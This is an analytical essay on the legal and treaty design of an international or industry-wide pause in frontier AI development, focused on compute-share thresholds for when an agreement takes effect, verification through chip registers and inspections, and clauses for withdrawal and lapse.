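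A state government could also help. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the state had ordered it. The state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise it, so it would not be enough for legislators to call on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework, though a statute might be. A state scheme that slowed companies nationwide would also face a challenge for burdening interstate trade.

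If the signers of the September accord wanted to add a slowdown to it, they would need legal authority behind the agreement, because informal support from the White House would not protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew about their scheme and tacitly approved it. A promise by one administration not to prosecute would also not bind the next.

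The simplest remedy is for Congress to order the slowdown. Companies that obey a law have not conspired, and the law applies to all of them on the same day, so a domestic pause would not need a participation threshold. If Congress instead permitted an agreement and left the companies to write it, the threshold would matter again.

The companies could start drafting a pause agreement before Congress acts. Firms that plan to merge sign a contract that takes effect only if the antitrust authorities allow it, and a pause agreement could work the same way. It would bind its signers once enough of them had joined and the government had given legal clearance. Requiring clearance would probably make signing much safer, because nobody would have agreed to restrain anything without permission, but it would also give the United States government a veto.

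## Tying restraint to a share of the world's AI computing power

None of the AI companies' 2026 pledges specified how much restraint by others would be enough. An agreement could set that threshold as a share of computing power, binding its signers once they together held, for example, 80% of the world's AI compute. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect once it had been ratified by countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

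The idea of tying AI restraint to a share of computing power mostly comes from treaty practice. Drafts of AI agreements often contain a "compute threshold", but this sets how much computing power brings a training run or a cluster of chips under the rules, not when the rules begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures into 34 kinds, from registers of chip locations to kill switches. None of the 34 makes an agreement take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's compute. The comparison covers enforcement and leaves out institutional design, so somebody may have proposed such a trigger elsewhere.

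### What makes compute countable

An agreement could instead weight its members by researchers, revenue or model quality, but researchers change jobs, revenue depends on much besides AI capability, and developers test their models in different ways. AI chips, by contrast, are physical objects that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. A register of chips could therefore start from a few manufacturers' sales records rather than buyers' own declarations.

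The best public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of an Nvidia H100. On this scale, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to named companies and another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. (They give these figures as numbers of chips, but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents.) The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had found the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. It is therefore much clearer who bought most of the world's AI chips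 than where those chips are.

### Shares by country

The usual reference point is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gave the United States about 75% of total performance, China 15% and all other countries 10%. These shares cover only the supercomputers in one dataset, not all the chips in the world. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch data on such systems up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

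Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* uses trade data to estimate that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 18% in the rest of the world. IFP, an American think tank, also puts the American share at roughly 75%. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% reflects a change of method as well as any real decline.

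The Federal Reserve notes that most international trade data use broad product codes that mix AI hardware with other goods, such as personal laptops. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling could explain the gap.

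China's share is lower when compute is counted by owner. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and from reports of sales by dealers in China. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows whether the authorities and the press uncover a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

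Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and access to Western clouds, and estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of Epoch's world total. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million, although ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

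As with the five labs, China's veto begins at 100% minus its share.

| What counts as China's compute | China's share | China has a veto at thresholds above |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the 2025 supercomputer dataset | 15% | 85% |
| Chips from official channels and Chinese factories, end of 2025 | 5% | 95% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 9% (range 7–13%) | 91% (range 87–93%) |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | 10% | 90% |
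| Chips in China plus rented Western cloud capacity | 13% | 87% |

### What the shares do to a threshold

The next table shows the limits for both sets of country shares. It counts the rest of the world as one bloc, although those countries would decide separately.

| | Shares of 75, 15 and 10% | Shares of 72, 10 and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement needs the United States above | 25% | 28% |
| The United States alone is enough up to | 75% | 72% |
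| The agreement needs China above | 85% | 90% |
| The agreement needs some of the rest above | 90% | 82% |

With the newer shares, any threshold up to 72% would let the United States start the agreement by itself, which would amount to slowing down alone.

A threshold of 80% is more useful. It requires the United States and another 8 points, which could come from China or from just under half of the rest of the world's 18, so China could not block the agreement on its own. To make China's membership necessary without naming it, the drafters would have to set the threshold above 90%. At 92%, China would have a veto, and the remaining countries would also have to supply at least 10 of their 18 points, so some of them could bargain over terms too.

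A threshold based on computing share therefore affects the two main rivals very differently. With any threshold above 28%, China could be sure that the agreement would never bind it while the United States stayed free, because the threshold could not be met without the United States. The United States would get the same assurance about China only from a threshold above 90%. Yet American opponents of a pause, such as the American Enterprise Institute, cite China as the reason to keep going. An 80% threshold would not require China to join before the agreement took effect, but American leaders could still insist on that when they decided whether to ratify.

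If China refused to join, other countries could also gain a veto. With a threshold of 85%, the agreement could lose only 5 more points of the world's AI computing power and still take effect. Any country with more than that would have the kind of veto that Russia had over Kyoto.

China might object that its weight would depend partly on American policy. IFP's estimates imply that China would get 2% to 5% of the new compute going to the two countries in 2026 if the United States exported no AI chips to China and none were smuggled in. If the United States allowed unrestricted sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, China would get 13% to 45%. China's own factories could not make up the difference soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could therefore weaken China's veto by tightening export controls before the count,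 and China would have reason to insist on a counting date that prevented this.

### Shares by company

Companies could join directly, in place of states. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's estimates of the AI compute held by the largest owners. The shares below are fractions of a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Veto at thresholds above |
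|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 83% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% | 88% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | 89% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 95% |
| Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | 5% | 95% |
| All others | about 5 million | 25% | – |

The five American companies could meet a 70% threshold on their own, and at any threshold below 75%, none of them could block the agreement by staying out. But most of them mainly rent their computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An agreement among owners would restrain the labs only if it required the owners to refuse certain work from their customers.

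The agreement could instead count the companies that use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers. The last two columns show the results if the agreement counted only their compute.

| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Veto at thresholds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 72% |
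| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 81% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 84% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 90% |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five used about 38% of the total. The rest went to smaller AI companies, to the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and to other uses. Even if every leading American lab signed, they could not meet a threshold of half the world's compute.

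Drafters could avoid this by counting only the compute of frontier developers, as the table does. But somebody would then have to decide which companies belong in the total, which would reopen the dispute over who is "near" the frontier. The table has no Chinese developers, for example, and adding them would reduce everyone else's share.

The intervals are also too wide to show whether DeepMind has a veto when the threshold is between 64% and 82%. If the other four developers are at their medians, DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 18% to 36%. The uncertainty comes from how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Google knows this split and could disclose it to an auditor.

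### Owners, tenants and hidden chips

Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Its chips could count towards the share of Malaysia, the United States or China. Inspectors can check a chip's location most easily, and sales records identify its first buyer, but the risk depends on who is using it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of cloud compute, or 3% to 45% of the world's stock. The upper figure is a limit, not a forecast. ChinaTalk argues that the American government should require cloud providers to identify their customers.

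Rented compute can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents belonging to the company that is now SpaceXAI. On the December 2025 figures, this contract would raise Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute from 19% to 24% and cut SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%. An agreement that counts both owners and users also needs a rule against counting a chip twice, like the Montreal Protocol's rule for the European Community and its member states.

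Compute is harder to attribute when a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch counts this compute for Anthropic, which paid for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it before 2026. Epoch says this choice may change the estimates by 10% to 25%. If OpenAI's figure rose by 25%, its share of the five labs' compute would go from 28% to 33%, and the other four could no longer reach a 70% threshold without it.

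When a lab pauses and gives up a rented data centre, the owner may also rent the chips to a lab outside the agreement. Stopping CFC production is different because it removes a country's output from the market. The risk that chips will be rented out again is a reason to bring in the cloud companies, even if the labs are the main parties.

Smuggled chips would probably be missing from any official count. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it obtained them in breach of American export controls, and might expose its suppliers to prosecution. Declaring them would raise China's weight, but would probably bring the chips under inspection. Hidden chips also make the threshold weaker than it looks. If 5% of the world's compute is missing from the register, signers with 80% of the declared total have declared only 76% of the real total.

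A party's share also depends on the unit used. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, projects that Chinese vendors will have about 13% of the world market for high-end cloud AI chips in 2026, apparently counting chips shipped. Their share of computing power would be much lower, since Chinese chips are generally weaker. Epoch AI measures computing power by peak 8-bit speed, which it warns does not perfectly reflect how useful a chip is in practice. Its *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. A party whose chips are better at one kind of work would prefer the unit that favours them.

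Even honest counts need correcting. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A correction of that size would raise a company's measured share from 24.5% to 25.8%, giving it a veto under a 75% threshold even if it had bought no more chips. The parties could prevent this by writing the shares into the agreement as a table, as the tax negotiators did, and accepting that some entries would be wrong.

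### Choosing the baseline date

An agreement would need a baseline date for measuring shares, as the ozone and climate treaties did, but compute grows so fast that any baseline would soon be outdated. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, double every nine months. The total stock tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling each year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 will make up a third of the stock by the end of 2026 and a ninth by the end of 2027.

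An old baseline is less misleading for shares than for totals because shares change more slowly, but the changes are still large enough to matter. The five largest American owners held 63% of the world's compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together they would have fallen short of a 70% threshold under the first baseline but met it under the second. Individual labs' shares can change faster. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading labs that together hold 20% and grow a third faster than the world as a whole would double their share in two and a half years.

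The signers' share would fall much faster if the agreement also stopped them from buying chips. Suppose the signers hold 80% of 20 million H100-equivalents and buy no more, while outsiders triple their stock each year. After one year the signers would hold 57% of the total, and after two years 31%. Outsiders could grow that fast only if the chipmakers, nearly all of which are in countries that might belong to the agreement, kept selling to them.

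If shares were measured at a future date, companies and countries would have a reason to build up computing power before then. Based on end-2025 figures, Microsoft would need about 750,000 more H100-equivalents to raise its share from 17% to just over 20%, enough to block an agreement with an 80% threshold. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped well over twice that many in the third quarter of 2026. CFC producers outside the United States may have raised their output for a similar reason during the ozone talks.

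Chip supply would limit such a rush. IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory makers cannot keep up with demand in 2026, and that some customers are offering twice the usual price. In the short run, companies rushing to beat the baseline date would mostly take chips from one another, which would drive up prices and give the richest companies more of the weight.

Measuring shares of computing power on a date that has already passed removes the incentive to build more to raise a company's share. The end of 2025 is a reasonable candidate, because outsiders have published estimates for it and nobody can now change what they owned then. But companies that have grown quickly since then would count for too little. The drafters could reduce this problem by using the old shares only to decide when the agreement starts, and setting the same absolute limits on training for everyone.

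### What a small share can build

The main objection to a compute-share trigger is that outsiders may need only a small share to build a dangerous model. A 90% threshold allows up to 10% of the world's compute to stay outside the agreement. On the 2025 figures, that is about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.74 million held by OpenAI, the largest user among the labs. Epoch AI says that a lab with 1 million could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

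The threshold would have to be about 97% to keep outsiders below what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs, used. Anyone with more than 3% would then have a veto, including all the large owners.

The objection is weaker if the outside compute belongs to many separate owners. Two million chips spread over a hundred companies and universities are much less dangerous than the same number in one company's hands. China's compute may also be less concentrated than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The danger therefore depends on the largest amount of compute that one outsider can bring together for a single project. A trigger could take this into account by requiring, for example, that the signers hold 80% of the world's compute and that no outsider holds more than 2%. The second condition would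 make the trigger safer but much harder to meet, because any company or country above 2% could block it by refusing to sign.

A fixed share protects less every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so more outsiders will have enough. Hidden sites also become harder to find, since a dangerous training run can fit in a smaller data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves each year, it would fall below 10,000 in a little over three years. A pause among the leaders might slow these gains, but it would not end them. The AI Futures Project lists continued improvements in running existing models efficiently as a weakness of even its strictest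 proposal.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give outsiders a further advantage. *America First* says Chinese labs produce models that lag the frontier by only months, and cites the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Developers cannot withdraw weights once they have published them. An outsider could use its smaller stock of compute to improve a published model, without having to run the first and largest stage of training itself.

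### Do outsiders stall when the leaders stop?

The usual reply is that followers have less to learn from once the leaders stop, because followers train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and copy or steal the leaders' methods. The AI Futures Project estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that American labs are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By this estimate, losing the chance to copy would add four to eight months. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated a similar catch-up time of thirteen or fourteen months.

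Both numbers are informed guesses. *America First* argues that pacing American labs alone might slow the whole field, but admits that this is "all speculation". Its evidence is mostly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of how much Kimi K3 owes to American models. It also credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs now use. The essay suggests measuring how much of each new non-American model's ability comes from American models.

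Even if the estimates are right, the reply supports only a temporary pause. Outsiders could keep learning from models the leaders had already released until they caught up. After that they would have to rely on their own research, with far less compute, but no rule would stop them. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing its own companies, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

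Poor security at American labs strengthens the reply somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that these labs are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they raced ahead, China might obtain their most capable systems soon after they were built. A lab that used a pause to protect its models could end up with a larger lead. This depends on labs improving their security during the pause, which the trigger doesn't require.

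The reply does not apply to an outsider already at the frontier. SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's compute, so an agreement among companies could meet a 95% threshold without it. OpenAI would have about 9%, and could stay outside an agreement with a 90% threshold. Neither company would have to wait for anyone else's models. A trigger that counts countries avoids this problem if the American government passes a law that binds every lab in the United States. The outsiders would then mostly be followers, and the estimate of about a year would apply.

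An agreement designed around that year might take effect at 80%, without China, and lapse after twelve months unless its members had reached 92%, which would require China to join. The United States could accept the first stage because it would expect to keep most of its lead for part of the year and could resume if the agreement lapsed. China would have to choose between joining and seeing the American labs start again. If it valued a lasting pause, it would have a reason to join, though it could first spend the year catching up.

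## What draft AI agreements say about taking effect, checking and ending

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit AI development. They have worked hardest on the limits and given less thought to what would start or end an agreement.

The 2023 *Coordinated Pausing* scheme, under which companies would stop after a failed test for dangerous capabilities, has no participation threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty for governments, under which a pause would also depend on danger. Members would set a training compute threshold, and public AI safety institutes would audit any model above it during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause.

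Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, but they do not make the two countries' membership a condition for its entry into force. Such a condition might be fairly easy to meet, because a state gives up little by joining until an institute finds a dangerous model. The difficulty would come then, because the treaty stops only the model that failed, whereas under *Coordinated Pausing* rivals with similar models stop too. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. If the American institute failed a model and its Chinese counterpart passed a similar one, the American company would stop alone. The treaty therefore needs a rule on whose findings count. China had no official national institute when the treaty was proposed, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together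 did similar work.

### A halt led by two countries

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. Its fifteen articles set terms for a halt that could last decades. They limit training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The last column shows how long 16 H100 chips would take, based on the paper's estimate that they perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

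| Training run | Rule for members | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed | up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | a week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited | over two years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of extra training on a model older than the agreement | prohibited | over ten weeks |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times as much as the ceiling allows. Members would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a site open to inspectors.

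The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make the ceiling ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then reproduce it in a week without permission.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision, and the two together could amend the agreement for every member. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may gain seats, but leave this to negotiation.

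### Writing the missing clause

Members would have 120 days from entry into force to register their chips, and would hold their first review conference after three years. But no article defines entry into force, so nobody could tell when either period began. Here is one way to fill the gap, using the weighted thresholds discussed earlier:

> This Agreement enters into force 30 days after all of these conditions are met:
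>
> 1. The United States and China have ratified it.
> 2. Other states holding at least four fifths of the remaining AI compute, as listed in Annex A, have ratified it.
> 3. Taiwan or South Korea has undertaken to apply the controls on chip production.
> 4. A preparatory commission has declared that inspectors are ready to work at the sites listed in Annex B.

The first condition gives two named states a veto, though the Council already gives them one. Naming China also avoids the argument over how to measure its share of the world's compute.

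The second condition covers all other states. On the trade-based estimate, they have 18% of AI compute, so states that together hold up to 3.6% of the world's compute could stay outside. That is about 700,000 H100-equivalents on the end-2025 figures, slightly more than SpaceXAI used. If the clause required only half of the remaining compute, states with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents could stay outside, which is more than OpenAI used. The stricter version gives a veto to any state with more than 3.6% of the world's compute. Such a state might use its veto to demand a seat on the Council, because otherwise it would have no vote on amendments after joining.

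A compute share measures who has chips, not who can make them, so the third condition covers manufacturing. TSMC is in Taiwan, and of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, two are South Korean and one is American. If the United States has joined, either Taiwan or South Korea could deny outsiders an essential part of the best AI chips, so the clause requires only one of them to join and gives neither a veto. Taiwan would have trouble ratifying a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without being a party, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

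### Does everyone have to join?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argue in a companion post that a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud access need not include every country. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out and become obsolete. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, the team think it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art hardware.

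This argument is convincing for countries that have few chips now. It is weaker for those with many, and the team agree that those countries must join. By the figures behind the table above, 1,000 H100s running together at half their peak speed could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in about 12 days. A state outside the agreement could therefore pass it with one modest data centre that it already owned, without building a new industry.

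Non-members cause other problems. Members have to pay to monitor them, which is hardest for small countries with weak intelligence services. Companies in non-member countries could undercut those in countries that join, so companies would lobby their governments to stay out. A few researchers could also move to a non-member and take scarce skills with them. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere.

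The MIRI Technical Governance Team also propose banning imports of AI services from non-members, similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with costs. But the draft would still let non-members rent members' chips over the cloud, subject to monitoring, so a country that only wanted ordinary AI services might see little reason to join. Ending this cloud access would make membership more valuable, but it would also push non-members towards unmonitored chips.

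Article XII, on "protective actions", contains the harshest measures. If a state in or outside the agreement were moving towards superintelligence, any member could use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence, but many lawyers reject force against a threat that is not imminent, and a non-member would not have agreed to any of it. Montreal's members had their own reasons to carry out their threat. Under this agreement, only governments that believe superintelligence could kill everyone would have a comparable reason, and even they might hesitate to bomb a country with nuclear weapons.

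### Checking has to start on the first day

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking of an agreement into three tasks: making sure that known sites obey the rules, following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They say the first two look technically feasible today. If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can cut its power, and if they cannot track a factory's output, they can halt production.

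Those last resorts make the conclusion hard to fault on technical grounds, but a government would have to let foreigners shut down part of a very valuable industry. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which would matter more as training became cheaper.

Finding hidden chips is the task expected to fail first. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could reach the draft's ceiling in little more than a day. But if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

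The MIRI draft bans large training runs as soon as the agreement takes effect but doesn't require the register of chips for another 120 days, which is a flaw. For those four months each side would have to take the other's word, and a state that planned to cheat could hide chips when it was least likely to be caught. Scher and colleagues mention a quicker alternative, in which members declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. They also want states to gather intelligence on each other's chips beforehand.

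The fourth condition in the clause goes further by requiring the commission to be ready before the agreement takes effect. The precedent is the test-ban treaty, whose monitoring network is already running. A reluctant government could use this condition to delay the agreement by keeping inspectors out of a listed site, so the commission should be able to declare itself ready by majority vote.

Inspections of suspicious sites have a similar weakness. They need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote against it, and gives the inspected state no vote. The MIRI draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive all the information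 the agreement's technical staff collected.

Some of the checking methods are still unproven:

- Chips could report on their own use, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress.
- Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones. This works with the training methods of 2025, which need fast connections. New methods might not.
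- Nobody knows how hard it would be to check what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues thought this less urgent in August 2025, because models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Anthropic's index of its own research suggests that this has since changed. An agreement that stopped training but let such models continue research would leave open one of the main routes to more capable AI.
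- The research ban would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside companies. The leading companies have perhaps 5,000 researchers, which is a manageable number, but a few people trying a different approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

### Leaving, lapsing and relaxing

An agreement can end when one member withdraws, when the whole agreement lapses, or when its limits gradually rise until they no longer restrain anyone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms and environmental treaties and found none with particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their terms on ending mainly deal with a state that wants to leave.

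The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty contained something close to a lapse clause. Any one member could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before its initial term was over. Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and a naval race followed.

If a treaty has no terms on leaving, general treaty law makes withdrawal difficult. A state can argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks the most likely case is an outsider that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But this argument works only for changes the parties did not foresee. Negotiators of an AI agreement would surely foresee that case, so they would do better to include it in the text as a ground for withdrawal.

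Like most arms treaties, the MIRI draft lets a state leave in extraordinary circumstances. It requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Finke recommends four months, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A member that saw an outsider start building could then leave before the outsider was ready to train a model. He assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict such a build-up. If they can do either, they have less need to leave quickly.

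Scher and colleagues propose the longer notice for a different reason. They see a departing state as a danger in itself, so it would have to use those 12 months to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this. They acknowledge the problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stronger options include switches that let each power permanently shut off the other's chips. A government would want to be very sure of an agreement before accepting such terms, so making an agreement harder to leave would probably also make it harder to bring into force.

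Without a lapse clause, the agreement would stay in force for the remaining parties after a major party left. If China gave notice and the United States followed a month later, China would be free of its obligations a month earlier. Each government therefore has a reason to give notice at the first sign that the other might, even if it would rather stay.

A lapse clause would remove that reason by releasing everyone on the same day. Suppose every country has joined, and the agreement lapses if its members hold less than 92% of the listed compute. It would lapse if China left with its 10%, but a country with 3% could leave without ending it. With an 85% threshold, the agreement would stay in force after China left, which the United States might not want.

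The drafters would also have to choose between using current shares and those in the original table. If the clause used current shares, outsiders could end the agreement by buying more chips, even if no member left. Only departures could trigger it under the original table, however much the outsiders grew. Controls on chip sales would make this choice less important.

A lapse clause also gives each large member a threat to use in later negotiations. A milder version would suspend the training limits for, say, 60 days after a large departure while the remaining members decided whether to continue. The chip register and inspections should stay in force throughout and for some months afterwards. Otherwise, members would be unable to check each other's data centres just when they were free to compete without limits again.

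The remaining question is when the limits should rise because AI has become safer. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Such conditions address safety directly but are hard to verify. A fixed end date would be easier to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer, and companies would spend the last months preparing to restart. Finke recommends combining the two. Members would accept a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for what followed. They could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This gets an agreement started sooner but postpones the argument about how much safety is enough until members have less patience.

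### Who should go first?

The case for starting with the United States and China depends on how quickly others could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to follow if both powers join, because most rely on one or the other for trade and technology. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI also puts these two first, followed by the European Union. The weakness is that either power can prevent the agreement from starting, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

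They also sketch how the two governments might reach binding limits. The governments would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would test inspection methods and tell each other about large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. None of the early steps needs a participation threshold, because a government gives up little by taking them. These steps would also build the trust and train the inspectors that a threshold agreement needs on its first day.

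Others would start at home or among democracies, as Amodei proposed in September. No foreign government can veto a domestic law. But if the AI Futures Project is right that slowing American companies alone would gain a year or so at most, a domestic slowdown is useful mainly for the time it gives to negotiate a wider agreement.

A group of states could also put pressure on the rest through trade. In a 2023 proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and colleagues call for an international body to certify states that enforce agreed AI standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Whether this drew in China would depend on how much its companies wanted access to the certified states' markets. The scheme could also divide the world into two blocs, each with its own AI industry.

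Some researchers think an AI treaty of any kind is out of reach for now. In the same review, Scholefield and colleagues describe how Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and Huw Roberts and colleagues, point to geopolitical rivalry, differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and slow ratification. These researchers prefer to strengthen existing institutions and non-binding agreements. The treaty record supports their concern about speed, since even the undemanding Paris Agreement took most of a year to enter into force, which is a long time at the current pace of AI. But non-binding agreements do not solve the problem of who stops first.

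The last group, which includes Amodei, judging by his November essay, would not want a pause even if everybody joined. Some in this group expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, so they think a short slowdown at the right moment would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They also respond to the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that a private company with superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Better inspection would not settle either dispute. A government that expects AI companies to solve alignment in time will see little to gain from a halt, whoever else signs.
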